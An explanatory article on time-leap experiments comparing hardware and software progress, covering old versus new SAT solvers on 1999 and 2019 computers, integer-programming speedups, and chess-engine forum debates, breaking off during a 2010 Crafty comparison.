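# Time-leap experiments: old solvers on new computers against new solvers on old computers

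## What is a time-leap experiment?

A time-leap experiment compares the progress of computers with the progress of the programs that run on them. The experimenter runs an old program on a modern computer and a modern program on an old computer to see which pair does better. The name comes from *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020), which reports such an experiment with programs that solve logical formulas. Others have tried rougher versions with chess programs, and mathematicians have worked out on paper what the result should be for programs that solve planning problems.

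A program from 2020 on a computer from 2020 far outperforms its counterpart from 2000 on a computer from 2000, but the total gain does not show how much came from the program and how much from the computer. A time-leap experiment addresses this problem. In mixed-integer programming, a branch of mathematical planning explained below, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speedup since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold, and attributes it to algorithms and hardware together. A millionfold gain could come from a computer a thousand times faster running a program a thousand times better, or equally from a computer ten times faster running a program a hundred thousand times better.

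Two programs and two computers make four combinations:

| | Old computer | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | the starting point | old-on-new |
| **Modern program** | new-on-old | present-day performance |

Moving along the top row changes only the computer, and moving down the left column changes only the program. A time-leap experiment compares the old program on the new computer with the new program on the old computer. If the new program on the old computer does better, improvements in the program outweighed improvements in the computer for that task over that period.

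The swap therefore measures the gain from hardware with the old program, and the gain from software on the old computer. It leaves out the bottom right cell, the new program on the new computer, which is how modern programs actually run. A modern program might be far better than the old one on a modern computer but hardly better on an old computer, in which case no single number can describe the software gain. An experimenter can check for this by filling in all four cells.

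### What the programs do

A SAT solver works on formulas whose variables are each either true or false. Fichte (2026), in *Modern SAT Solving*, a university lecture, defines the problem thus: given a formula, is there an assignment of values to its variables under which it comes out true? Take the formula

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z).

If the solver guesses that x is true, the second bracket forces y to be true, the third then forces z to be true, and every bracket holds, so the answer is yes. Suppose we add a fourth bracket, (not y or not z). With x true, y must again be true, but now z must be both true and false, which is impossible. The solver backs up and tries x false, but the first bracket then forces y to be true, which leads to the same contradiction. The solver has now proved that no assignment works, using two guesses instead of checking all eight rows of a full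 list.

The method that dominated the field in the early 1990s was built on guessing, following out the consequences and backing up at a contradiction. Fichte and colleagues recount that a newer family of solvers took over in the late 1990s. After a contradiction, these solvers add a bracket to the formula that records the cause. In the example, the first failure shows that y cannot be true whatever x is, and a solver that records this does not have to work it out again.

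A chess engine takes a position and returns a move. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan distinguishes three components: a representation of the board that generates the legal moves, an evaluation that turns a position into a number, and a search. Engines commonly count in hundredths of a pawn, with a rook worth about 500. Suppose a rook can capture a pawn that the enemy king protects. A search one move deep counts a gain of 100 and recommends the capture. A search two moves deep finds that the king can then take the rook, and scores the capture at minus 400, so any quiet move that loses nothing is better. The engine applies this reasoning at every level of the search, assuming that each side picks its own best move.

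The third kind of program finds the best plan under constraints. In linear programming (LP), both the quantity to maximise or minimise and the constraints are sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) defines mixed-integer programming (MIP) as LP in which some or all of the variables must also be whole numbers. Airlines, electricity companies, and planners of timetables and supply chains use such programs.

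For example, a joiner has 24 hours and 6 sheets of plywood. A desk takes 6 hours and 1 sheet and earns a profit of 5, and a bookcase takes 4 hours and 2 sheets and earns 4. An LP solver, which may use fractions, returns 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases, for a profit of 21. The joiner can't sell half a bookcase, and rounding down to 3 desks and 1 bookcase earns 19, which is less than the best whole-number plan earns.

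A MIP solver splits the problem into two cases, one where the joiner makes at most 1 bookcase and one where he makes at least 2, and solves each as an LP. With at least 2 bookcases, the profit cannexceed 18. With at most 1, the LP gives 3⅓ desks and a profit of 20⅔, so the solver splits this case again, into at most 3 desks and at least 4. With at most 3 desks, the profit is 19. With at least 4, the LP gives 4 desks, no bookcases and a profit of 20. No other branch can beat 20, so the solver can stop, having proved that this plan is the best. This procedure is called branch and bound.

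A pure LP needs no such branching. The other problems all lead to a tree of possibilities, because early choices lead to further choices, and the program cannot determine in advance which will turn out well. A *node* is one point in the tree: a partial assignment for a SAT solver, a position for a chess engine, or a subproblem such as "at most 1 bookcase" for a MIP solver. The joiner's tree has five nodes, counting the original problem.

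These trees grow fast. A hundred true-or-false variables have about 10^30 possible assignments. A typical chess position has between 30 and 40 possible moves, so at 35 moves a turn there are about 1.5 million ways to play the next four turns, two by each side.

A faster computer searches more nodes per second, while a better program can reach the same answer by searching fewer nodes or can judge each one more accurately. Chess engines have long used alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. According to Regan, such pruning can cut the effective number of branches at each turn to about 6. Over four turns, that leaves about 1,300 lines of play instead of the 1.5 million.

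Bixby also gives an example from integer programming. On one production-scheduling model, the 1997 version of CPLEX, a commercial solver, explored 489,870 nodes to find the optimal plan, while the 2007 version needed only 12. Processor speed does not affect the node count, so the reduction comes from the software, although the newer version may do more work at each node.

### How to score them

A solver would run for years on some *instances* (the specific problems it is given), so experimenters set a time limit and count how many instances it finishes. Fichte and colleagues allowed 900 seconds per instance, the default in SAT competitions. Bixby allowed 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. In that time, a 2015 version of the Gurobi solver found provably optimal answers to 75% of 3,550 models.

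Such a count is easy to understand but loses information. A solver that would have finished one second after the limit gets the same zero as one that would have needed a century. The count also cannot distinguish between solvers if the instances are so easy that every solver finishes them all, or so hard that none finishes any.

Running time is a finer measure than the number of instances solved, because it shows how much faster one program is than the other. But when the old program doesn't finish an instance within the time limit, the experimenter has only a lower bound on its running time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which reproduces a long record of MIP speedups, says that setting a maximum search time is reasonable but that the overall speedup is likely to be sensitive to it.

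When several solvers represent an era, the experimenter also has to combine their scores. One way is to use the *virtual best solver*, an imaginary program that gets the group's best result on each instance. If solver A finishes instances 1 and 2, and solver B finishes 2 and 3, the virtual best solver finishes all three, with the faster of the two times on instance 2. This shows what the era's solvers could do collectively. But it overstates the performance a user with one computer could expect, since that user would have to know beforehand which solver to pick for each instance. It also favors groups whose solvers have different strengths.

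Chess has no instances to solve, so programmers let engines play matches and convert the results into Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the expected score per game, with a draw counting half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player with a rating lead of 200 points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76 per game, and so should score about 76 points in 100 games. The formula can also be used to convert a match result into a rating difference. A score of 60 out of 100 corresponds to a rating lead of about 70 points.

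Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and large differences are hard to measure. An engine that loses every game could be 500 or 1,500 points weaker than its opponent. The usual remedy is to add opponents of intermediate strength, and engines from different decades can need many of them. In *Hardware vs Software*, a discussion that chess programmers began in 2008 on the forum TalkChess, Michiguel compared this to finding the height of a building by measuring each storey and adding up the results.

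### Where the idea came from

The SAT experiment grew out of a thought experiment about integer programming. In *Planet der Algorithmen*, a book for general readers, the German mathematician Stiller (2015) imagined two teams in 1990 with the same integer program to solve. Each team can make a short trip to 2014. Team 1 brings back a laptop and runs the best method of 1990 on it. Team 2 brings back the best method of 2014 and runs it on its 1990 computer. By Stiller's figures, Team 1 solves the problem 6,500 times faster than was possible without time travel, and Team 2 solves it 870,000 times faster.

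A little algebra shows what such a contest measures. Call the *hardware factor* H the number of times faster the new computer runs the same program. Call the *software factor* S the number of times more computing the old program needs to match the new one at a stated level of performance, here solving the given problem. If the old program took a time T on the old computer, then

- old-on-new takes T/H,
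- new-on-old takes T/S,

and new-on-old is faster by the ratio of the two, S/H. For Stiller's teams this is 870,000/6,500, or about 134. A swap scored by running time thus yields the ratio of the two factors. One scored by a chess match or by counting solved instances shows which factor is larger, but gives no direct measure of how much larger.

Stiller illustrates this with the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, a vast planning problem. If the 2014 method produces a plan in one minute, the 1990 method would take 870,000 minutes on the same machine, or about 604 days. The roads into the city would have reopened long before it finished.

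Bixby, a co-founder of the company that makes Gurobi, ended a talk the same year with the same choice, asking whether one would rather solve a MIP with current methods on a 1991 machine or with 1991 methods on a current machine. He chose current methods on the old machine, which he estimated would be faster by a factor of about 400. His slides give a software speedup of a little over 1.1 million since 1991, which implies a hardware speedup of roughly 2,750. Stiller's factor of 134 differs from Bixby's 400 mostly because the two made different assumptions about the computers; their software estimates are nearly the same. Both answers rest on estimated factors, and neither was confirmed by running a modern solver on a 1990s machine.

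Fichte and colleagues credit Stiller with the idea and carried it out by running SAT solvers on actual computers from 1999 and 2019. The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one.

Chess programmers had reached the same design some years before Stiller's book, while arguing over whether stronger play was due more to faster computers or to better programs. Bob and Don, in *Hardware vs Software*, took the side of the computers. Bob is Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty. He laid out all four combinations of old and new programs and computers, each to play against the same fixed opponent. Uri Blass, in the same discussion, took the side of the programs and proposed settling the matter by playing an old program on a new computer against a new program on an old computer.

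### Why these fields suit the test

A time-leap experiment is hard to imagine with word processors, because one from 2020 does different things from one made in 2000, the older one cannot open the newer one's files, and there is no agreed score for comparing them. SAT solving has none of these problems. Researchers proposed a standard format for formulas in 1993 and still use it, so a solver from 1996 and one from 2019 can read the same file. The field held its first competition around 1992 and has detailed results from 2002 onwards. Chess has stayed the same while its engines changed, and the World Chess Federation adopted Elo ratings at the start of the 1970s.

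Progress in linear and integer programming is well recorded because companies have long paid for faster solvers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* points out that distinct releases of CPLEX and Gurobi can be compared on the same hardware. On a benchmark of 1,892 problems, software improvements alone doubled the speed every 13 months for 21 years. The paper adds that the head of Gurobi designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large progress.

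The qualities that make these fields convenient for time-leap experiments may also make them untypical. Competitions and paying customers give programmers a reason to keep improving their solvers, and a clear score lets them see at once whether a change has helped. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviewed studies from several parts of computer science and found that gains from algorithms were on a par with those from hardware but very uneven. Some domains stagnated while others improved rapidly. In a stagnant field, the old solver on the new computer would do better, but few people have had a reason to run the experiment there.

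## Do 2019 SAT solvers on a 1999 computer beat older solvers on a 2019 computer?

The two sides performed almost equally. Fichte and colleagues ran three solvers from 2003 on a 2019 computer and three solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer, giving both sides the same 200 formulas. The best solver on each side finished 105 in time. The new solvers on the old computer had a slightly higher average, 92 formulas against 91, but the old solvers on the new computer finished more distinct formulas between them. These figures come from a revised version of the experiment, dated February 2021. The first version, from 2020, had two other solvers on the old side and partly different results, because some of the old programs gave wrong answers that the team had not checked.

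### The computers and the solvers

The team wanted the oldest computer that could still run modern solvers, and collected about a dozen machines from friends and colleagues, the earliest from 1995. A current operating system and solver need at least 1 GB of memory, and a Pentium II from 1998 can use only half that. So they chose a Pentium III from 1999 with 1.5 GB, running at 467 MHz. They also ran solvers on a Sun computer from about 2000 and got very similar results, usually with a few more instances solved.

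The modern computer, bought in 2019, has two 2.6 GHz Intel Xeon processors and 128 GB of memory. Each solver could use only 512 MB on either computer, because Intel machines from around 2002 rarely had more. Trial runs with 1 GB made little difference. The team held the modern processors to their base speed, because the higher speed they can reach varies with temperature. They also left out parallel solvers, which divide the work among many processors, because the old computer has only one. The experiment therefore tests how fast a modern processor runs a single program in a small memory, and excludes the gains from larger memories and additional processors.

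The old solvers are Forklift, siege and Jerusat, all from 2003. The new solvers are Glucose, from 2016, and MapleSat19 and CaDiCaL, which came first and second in the 2019 SAT Race, one of the field's regular competitions. The computers are twenty years apart but the solvers only thirteen to sixteen, so the comparison includes a few more years of progress in hardware than in solvers.

All six solvers learn from contradictions, which SAT researchers call *clause learning* because they call a bracket a *clause*. The new solvers also simplify the formula, which is called *preprocessing* when it happens before the search. Suppose a formula contains (x or y) and (not x or z), and x occurs nowhere else. If x is false, y must be true, and if x is true, z must be true. A preprocessor can therefore replace both clauses with (y or z), and the solver never has to guess x. Many recent solvers also simplify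 the formula during the search.

### Choosing the 200 formulas

A useful set of instances had to be easy enough for an old computer and hard enough to show differences between modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues tried several collections with Glucose on a modern machine. The oldest, from a 1992–93 challenge, has 241 instances, and Glucose solved almost all in less than a second each. SATLIB has more than 50,000, but Glucose took about a third of a second on average for those it solved. SATLIB also leans towards random and handmade puzzles. The competitions from 2002 to 2019 offered thousands of more interesting formulas, but some of the recent ones are so large that the team saw no way to run them on the old computer.

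The experiment used a ready-made set of 200 instances called set-asp-gauss. Its makers took instances from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, graded them by how hard they are in practice, and sampled them along a bell curve, so that most are of medium difficulty. On the modern machine, Glucose solved 189 of them, taking 86 seconds on average, and old solvers could still solve many.

This choice probably helps the new solvers a little because, as Fichte and colleagues mention, developers have widely used the set to tune their solvers. Nobody could have tuned Forklift, siege and Jerusat on it, since in 2003 these formulas had not yet appeared in a competition. The effect of excluding very large formulas is harder to judge, because such formulas would be difficult for both an old solver and an old computer.

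### The result under different scores

The table gives the number of instances, out of 200, that each solver finished within 900 seconds.

| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| siege (version 3) | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| Virtual best of these three | | 53 | 134 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
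| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| Virtual best of these three | | 124 | 198 |

Compared solver by solver, the new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new computer. The best solver in each group solved 105 instances, the worst solved 72 and 71, and the averages were 92.3 and 90.7. Fichte and colleagues also paired each new solver with each old one, gave a point to whichever solved more instances, and reported a score of four to three for the new solvers. According to their table, the score should be five to three with one tie, since MapleSat19 on the old computer solved one more instance than Jerusat on the new one.

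The order reverses for the virtual best solvers, with 134 instances solved by the old solvers on the new computer and 124 by the new solvers on the old one. The old solvers have more varied strengths. Jerusat and siege solve 29 instances that Forklift missed, whereas CaDiCaL and MapleSat19 solve only 19 that Glucose missed. Someone able to run three solvers side by side would solve more instances with the old solvers on the new computer.

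The margins between individual solvers are too small to mean much. Four of the six solvers took part in both versions of the experiment, and the number of instances each solved on the old computer changed by up to six between versions. Siege went from 37 to 43, and MapleSat19 from 77 to 72. The two averages differ by less than two instances. Fichte and colleagues see no clear winner, though they conclude that progress in algorithms has been at least as important as progress in hardware.

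The old solvers solved an average of 41 instances on the old computer, and the new solvers solved an average of 186 on the new one. Changing only the computer added about 49 instances to the average and changing only the solvers added about 51, but changing both added 145. Because the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, there is no obvious way to divide it between the computer and the solvers.

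### Why the starting year matters

Fichte and colleagues also ran several solvers that were on neither side. The results for some of these show how much the draw depended on choosing 2003 as the year for the old solvers.

| Solver | Year | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| satz | 1998 | 9 |
| SATO | 2000 | 19 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 62 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 105 |
| siege (version 4) | 2004 | 116 |
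| MiniSat | 2008 | 173 |

The figure to beat is the 105 that Glucose solved on the 1999 computer. Satz and SATO, which are about as old as that computer, come nowhere near it. The 2004 version of siege beats it, and so would have given the victory to the hardware side had the team allowed solvers one year younger. (The count for zChaff is doubtful, because it gave nine wrong answers.)

Software would therefore have won by a wide margin if the experiment had compared about twenty years of progress in each. The steep rise between 2000 and 2003 reflects the arrival of fast clause-learning solvers. Fichte and colleagues left that step out of the main contest because they wanted to compare solvers of the modern type with one another, and others had already studied the advance over plain backtracking. Their draw applies to the years after clause learning had taken hold, and it understates what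 software gained over the whole period.

### Wrong answers in the first version

In the 2020 version, the old solvers were siege, zChaff and Grasp, a pioneering clause-learning solver from 1996. They solved 93, 71 and 76 instances on the new computer. The three new solvers, the same as in the revision, solved 106, 98 and 77 on the old computer. The two virtual best solvers tied at 124.

In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) called this experiment "bogus" because it ignored contradictions between the solvers' answers. On one formula from the 2012 competition, zChaff and Grasp both report that a satisfying assignment exists, zChaff within a tenth of a second and without making a single guess. Every other solver correctly reports that there is none. Biere and colleagues counted nine discrepancies among the old solvers on the new computer, excluding problems that only zChaff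 had solved, and seven among the new solvers on the old Sun machine. In their view, a proper count would have made the new solvers look much better.

Such errors can come from code outside the solving method. When Biere and colleagues repaired old solvers for their own study, they traced wrong results to the code that reads the input and, in zChaff's case, to code unsuited to 64-bit computers. The input code had fixed limits on the size of a formula, so a solver could cut off a long clause without warning and then solve a different formula.

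For the revision, Fichte and colleagues checked whether each answer was right. They dropped zChaff and Grasp, whose input-reading code has a bug that makes its behavior unpredictable. The replacements were Jerusat, which had given one wrong answer on another machine, and Forklift, which they found in a newly opened archive of old solvers. They also lowered the speed of the modern processors from 3.0 to 2.6 GHz. Forklift was much stronger than the solvers it replaced, and the average for old solvers on new computers rose from 80 instances to 91 despite the slower clock, an outcome Biere and colleagues had not expected. The result of such a comparison can thus depend on which old solvers survive in working order.

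In the first version, Grasp solved 73 instances on the 1999 computer and only 76 on the 2019 one, while siege gained 56. Grasp was not reading its input reliably, so that comparison has no value. In the revised table, every older solver solves substantially more instances on the 2019 computer, with gains ranging from 33 for Jerusat to 62 for Forklift.

### The champion that did badly on the old computer

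Another result remains puzzling after the revision. MapleSat19 won the 2019 race, and on the modern computer it is level with Glucose and CaDiCaL. On the old computer, however, it solved only 72 instances, while Glucose solved 105, CaDiCaL 100, and MiniSat, from 2008, 83.

Fichte and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. One possible cause was memory, because MapleSat19 keeps a short fingerprint of each learned clause even after deleting the clause, but they did not see the computer run out of memory. They found a similar drop in Lingeling, another solver with a long history. Its 2019 version does about as well as its 2011 version on the new computer but clearly worse on the old one. The 2011, 2013 and 2019 versions solved 80, 85 and 67 instances on the old computer, and 177, 186 and 178 on the new one.

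They therefore suspect that the developers had tuned both programs to modern computers. Modern processors have large caches (very fast memory close to the processor), and a program whose data fit in a large cache may slow down badly when the cache is small. The rules for what to learn and when to restart the search may also contribute. Simplifying during the search is a less likely cause, because CaDiCaL does that too and shows no such drop.

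A program can also fit the speed of its authors' computers more directly. Biere and colleagues describe a 2016 relative of MapleSat19 that changes how it chooses guesses after 2,500 seconds. On a slower computer, the change comes after far less searching. Later versions switch at more regular intervals, so this rule does not explain MapleSat19's result, but other settings may have a similar effect.

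If tuning is the cause, the counts for new solvers on old hardware understate what modern methods could do on a 1999 computer, since a developer could presumably tune MapleSat19 for a Pentium III. Fichte and colleagues decided against an open call for entries because developers would optimize their modern solvers for old hardware and distort the comparison with older solvers.

Old solvers can also be well suited to a new computer. Siege and Jerusat were only five solved instances apart on the 1999 computer but 25 apart on the 2019 one. Siege's author had designed it to use the cache well, so Fichte and colleagues were not surprised that it benefited from a larger cache.

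### Knuth's solvers

The solvers in the main contest differ in more than their basic method, such as in their programmers' skill and attention to detail. To isolate the effect of the method, Fichte and colleagues ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in the styles of several periods for *The Art of Computer Programming*. Knuth wrote them all in a uniform way, without tricks for particular hardware. One uses plain backtracking, another tries out the consequences of possible guesses before committing to one, and a third learns clauses. Each can run with or without Knuth's preprocessor.

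| Knuth's program | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 6 | 6 |
| Backtracking, with preprocessing | 12 | 12 |
| Looking ahead | 16 | 19 |
| Looking ahead, with preprocessing | 16 | 23 |
| Clause learning | 30 | 98 |
| Clause learning, with preprocessing | 36 | 111 |

Clause learning on the old computer beat backtracking on the new one, solving 30 instances to backtracking's 6. With preprocessing added to both, clause learning solved 36 and backtracking 12.

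The older methods gained little from the faster computer. Backtracking solved no additional instances, while clause learning solved 68 more. Satz and SATO, real solvers from around 2000, each solved two more. Fichte and colleagues conclude that only solvers with modern techniques benefit from modern hardware.

A likely reason is that each additional variable can double the size of a backtracking solver's search tree. At that rate, a computer 32 times as fast can handle only five more variables in the same time, and few of the 200 formulas will fall within that range. Clause learning shrinks the tree, so a moderate increase in speed brings many more formulas within reach. On these formulas, a 2019 computer therefore offered little advantage over the Pentium III to someone with only a backtracking solver.

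In the 2020 version, this part of the experiment had the opposite result. Backtracking with preprocessing solved 45 instances on the new computer, while clause learning solved 31 on the old one, which suggested that fast hardware could make up for an outdated method. In the revised version, with the answers checked, the number solved by backtracking with preprocessing fell from 45 to 12.

Knuth's programs are good for comparing ideas but less so for comparing periods, because he published them in 2015 and could draw on decades of experience. On the new computer, his clause-learning program with preprocessing solved more instances than Forklift, even though specialists wrote Forklift in 2003.

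### The SAT Museum

The draw rests on a single set of 200 formulas. Biere and colleagues tested the software much more broadly. For their SAT Museum, they collected competition winners from 1992 onwards, along with some historically important solvers such as Grasp, and ran them all on the same Xeon machine from 2016. Each solver had 5,000 seconds per instance and up to 127 GB of memory. They ran both old and new solvers on a modern computer, but did not test any on an old one.

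Two prominent researchers, Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, had said in talks that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in performance for close to two decades. In response, Biere and colleagues set out to show that solvers were still getting faster.

Biere, Fleury and colleagues repaired the old programs before running them, which Fichte and colleagues had not done. Their 2023 talk on the project, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, gives the total length of the patches as 9,758 lines. After the repairs, no two solvers contradicted each other on any of the six competition sets in the original study.

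The counts below come from that talk and from a later one, *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024), which added a set of 5,355 instances from an anniversary track of the 2022 competition. The size of each set is in brackets.

| Solver | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2020 set (400) | 2022 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1997 | 3 | 35 | 14 | 7 | 795 |
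| BerkMin, 2003 | 48 | 125 | 47 | 77 | 2,142 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 67 | 193 | 112 | 190 | 3,027 |
| Glucose, 2011 | 75 | 212 | 140 | 191 | 3,214 |
| MapleSat19, 2019 | 80 | 235 | 206 | 245 | 3,703 |
| Kissat, 2022 | 80 | 249 | 277 | 281 | 3,930 |

On every set, including the one from 2011, the newer solvers in the table do at least as well as the older ones. This answers an objection by Laurent Simon, one of the founders of the modern competitions, who had suggested that recent competitions choose instances in a way that favors recent solvers and that the pattern might not appear on the 2011 set.

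The measured amount of progress in SAT solving depends heavily on the year of the test set. Kissat solves twice as many instances as BerkMin on the 2011 set and almost six times as many on the 2020 set. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since Kissat solves most of the 2011 set and has little room to improve.

These results also contain evidence for both sides of the argument about breakthroughs. On the anniversary set, the five years from BerkMin to MiniSat added 885 instances and the next fourteen years added 903, so progress slowed but continued. On the 2020 set, the larger gain came after 2008. Biere and colleagues see improvement in jumps every three to five years. They attribute a jump around 2006 to preprocessing and a later, less consistent one to a combination of techniques.

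In the experiment by Fichte and colleagues, MapleSat19 solved 187 of the 200 formulas on the 2019 computer and BerkMin solved 88, a ratio of 2.1. In the Museum, the ratio between the same two solvers is 1.9 on the 2011 set and 4.4 on the 2020 set. The experiment's ratio is close to the one for 2011, as expected, since its formulas date from about that time. On formulas from 2020, the old solvers on the new computer would probably have done much worse. It is not known whether the new solvers on the old computer would have done worse too, and this is hard to test because some of the newer formulas are too large for the old computer.

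### Do developers train for the test?

Solver developers test their ideas on the instances of past competitions, which Biere and colleagues name as a threat to their conclusions. The 2022 winner builds on the 2021 winner, and its developers had access to the 2021 instances. It solved 290 of those, while the 2021 winner solved 284. On the 2022 instances, which neither team had seen, the 2022 winner solved 281 and the 2021 winner 284. On the 2023 instances, also new to both, the 2022 winner solved 232 and the 2021 winner 223. These differences are too small to show much about whether training explains the newer solver's lead on the 2021 instances. The 2002 set is a better safeguard, because Biere and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone trained a 2022 solver on such old formulas.

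Entrants can also influence the test, because competitions ask them to submit instances. In 2023, several teams relied on techniques for hard combinatorial puzzles and, in the view of Biere and colleagues, arguably submitted puzzles that suited those techniques. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL solved 256 of the 400 instances in the 2023 set, while the winners of 2020, 2021 and 2022 solved between 220 and 232. On the 2022 set, it was behind all three. An experimenter who picked the 2023 set could conclude that solvers got worse after 2019.

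Biere and colleagues also acknowledge that they have a stake in the result. All of them have organized or taken part in the competitions, which benefit from evidence of steady progress. They have published their solvers, patches and data so that others can repeat the work.

### Solvers inside other programs

Competitions test one formula at a time, but many applications call a SAT solver repeatedly on related formulas. In *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT*, Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva asked whether recent improvements help in such cases. One application they tested was MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. According to a summary by Biere and colleagues, the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 did not improve on MiniSat on MaxSAT instances, except in two families of problems.

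If a newer solver is no better than MiniSat on the same computer, MiniSat on a faster computer will beat the newer solver on a slower one. So for this use of SAT solvers, a swap reaching back to 2008 would very probably favor the older solver on the newer computer, even though the same solvers show large gains in competitions.

The finding does not extend to every program that calls a solver repeatedly. Biere and colleagues cite later work on finding variables that have the same value in every solution, in which CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin. They also cite a 2020 comparison by Dutertre that used formulas about fixed-length binary numbers, a type of formula that arises in checking software and hardware. The 2019 solvers in that study improved on MiniSat, but they ranked differently than in the competition.

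## What did the first chess comparisons across computer generations show?

Chess programmers found that better software alone had made engines several hundred Elo points stronger within ten or fifteen years. They could not agree on whether faster computers had contributed more, because they disputed both how much faster computers had become at running chess engines and how many Elo points a doubling of speed is worth. The evidence comes from two arguments on the forum TalkChess, in 2008–09 and 2010, and from a 2014 match between an engine on a phone and an older one on a desktop.

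### Rybka and Fritz, 2008–09

The first argument began with a remark by Robert Hyatt at a tournament in 2008. Another programmer remembered him saying that software had played no serious part in the rise of engine ratings. In the thread that followed, Hyatt and Don Dailey, another experienced chess programmer, both defended the importance of hardware, which Dailey called "not even arguable".

The programmer who had reported the remark answered that better pruning had cut the effective number of branches at each turn from about 4 in the early 1990s to about 2. Over 20 turns, that would make the search tree about a million (2^20) times smaller, and the programmer argued that surely no computer had sped up that much since 1992. Uri Blass also believed that software had contributed more than hardware, but he rejected this calculation. A program that prunes heavily plays worse than a thorough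 one searching to the same depth, so the smaller tree overstates the gain.

Hyatt based his hardware factor on his own engine, Crafty. In the exchange between Bob and Don and their opponents, he explained that Crafty searched just under 100,000 nodes per second on a 300 MHz Pentium II in late 1998 and about 20 million on a four-core Intel i7 ten years later, a factor of 200. But four cores searching one tree duplicate some of each other's work, and in Bob and Don's earlier tests Crafty had run only about 3.4 times faster on four processors than on one. Hyatt therefore lowered the factor to 170.

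He lowered his estimate further when others pointed to faster machines from 1998. At 125,000 nodes per second for the old computer, the speed ratio was 160, or 132 after the parallel overhead. At 150,000 it was 110, and he then offered to settle on 100. Blass preferred 75, which he got by multiplying the speed ratios, as he remembered them, between successive test machines of the SSDF, a Swedish group that rates chess engines. Dailey had at first been willing to accept 32, the ratio implied by a doubling every two years.

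To compare the software, Blass used the CCRL, a rating list whose testers run all engines at a time limit adjusted to the same processor. In the thread by Bob and Don, he gave ratings of 3177 for Rybka 3, the strongest engine of 2008, and 2642 for Fritz 5.32, one of the strongest of 1998. Hyatt suspected that Fritz's rating came from games played ten years earlier. Blass replied that Fritz had played 2,132 games, all in the previous five years.

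The difference is 535 Elo points. Another participant suggested 75 Elo for each doubling of speed. At that rate, the software gain equals about 7.1 doublings, or a 140-fold increase in speed. Hardware therefore contributed more than software if computers became 200 times faster, but less if they became 75 times faster. At Hyatt's intermediate figure of 132, the two contributions are nearly equal.

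A match with a time handicap could have tested this directly, and Kai Laskos wrote as if he had the result of one. In Bob and Don's thread, he stated that Rybka could beat Fritz 5 with 1/200 of its time. He gave no score, number of games, time limit or settings, so nobody can check the claim. Elsewhere he wrote that Rybka would win at 64 to 1 against Fritz 5.32 and could stand a handicap of about 2^8, or 256, which he equated with some 550 Elo. That is about 69 Elo for each of the eight doublings, so he may have worked out the handicap from the ratings. Dailey said he would have to see Rybka win at 200 to 1 before he believed it, and Blass, who was on Laskos's side, would not predict that it would win.

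Participants did report some other handicap games. Blass mentioned a 100-game match in which an earlier Rybka beat Movei, an engine he considered stronger than Fritz 5.32, with 7 minutes for every 100 Movei had. Hyatt gave the current Crafty 100 times as much time as Glaurung 2, another recent engine, and stopped after 450 games, when Crafty had 449 wins and one draw. This shows that a hundredfold speedup is a large advantage, but it doesn't show how much software had improved, because both programs were modern. The score is also too lopsided to give a reliable rating difference.

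The SSDF had played games between physically different computers. Rybka 3, running on a single-core 1.2 GHz machine, beat Deep Shredder 11 by 20–19 and drew 20–20 with Zappa Mexico II. Both opponents ran on a four-core 2.4 GHz machine that Blass estimated to be ten times faster. Blass considered both opponents clearly stronger than Fruit, the leading single-processor program of 2005, and concluded that software had gained more than a factor of ten in three years. Because Rybka was unusually strong, the games are a good measure of its lead over its contemporaries but a weaker measure of progress across the field.

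The same machines also allow a rough check on how many rating points a doubling of speed adds. ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* gives Deep Rybka 3 a rating of 3066 on the slower machine and 3227 on the faster one. If the second is ten times faster, each doubling added about 48 points. At that rate, the 535-point gap between Rybka and Fritz would equal 11 doublings, or a speedup of about 2,000 times, and software would easily beat hardware. But 48 points is probably too low for the slower machines of the 1990s, because a doubling tends to add less the faster an engine already runs.

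Nobody played the decisive match. Hyatt estimated that a 60-move game would take almost two hours if Rybka had one second a move and Fritz had 100. His cluster could play 256 games at a time, but he expected critics to reject such fast play and demand one minute a move against 100 minutes, which he was not prepared to run.

The two sides also disagreed about which programs to use. Hyatt and Dailey wanted an old and a new version of the same program, and Hyatt ruled out Rybka because it had no version from ten years before. Dailey called Rybka a freak, too strong to represent the software of its day, though he later agreed to use it. A participant called Dirt objected that comparing Fritz with Fritz would only measure progress in Fritz, and that measuring progress in chess software required using the best program at each date.

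### Crafty against its older self, 2010

In 2010, Hyatt ran the test with two versions of one program, Crafty. The old version was 10.18, which he dated to 1995, although he released it only after it had played in the 1996 world microcomputer championship in Jakarta. The new version was 23.4. According to *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware*, both versions ran on the same cluster with the same time limit and opponents, and with nearly the same amount of memory for storing positions already searched.

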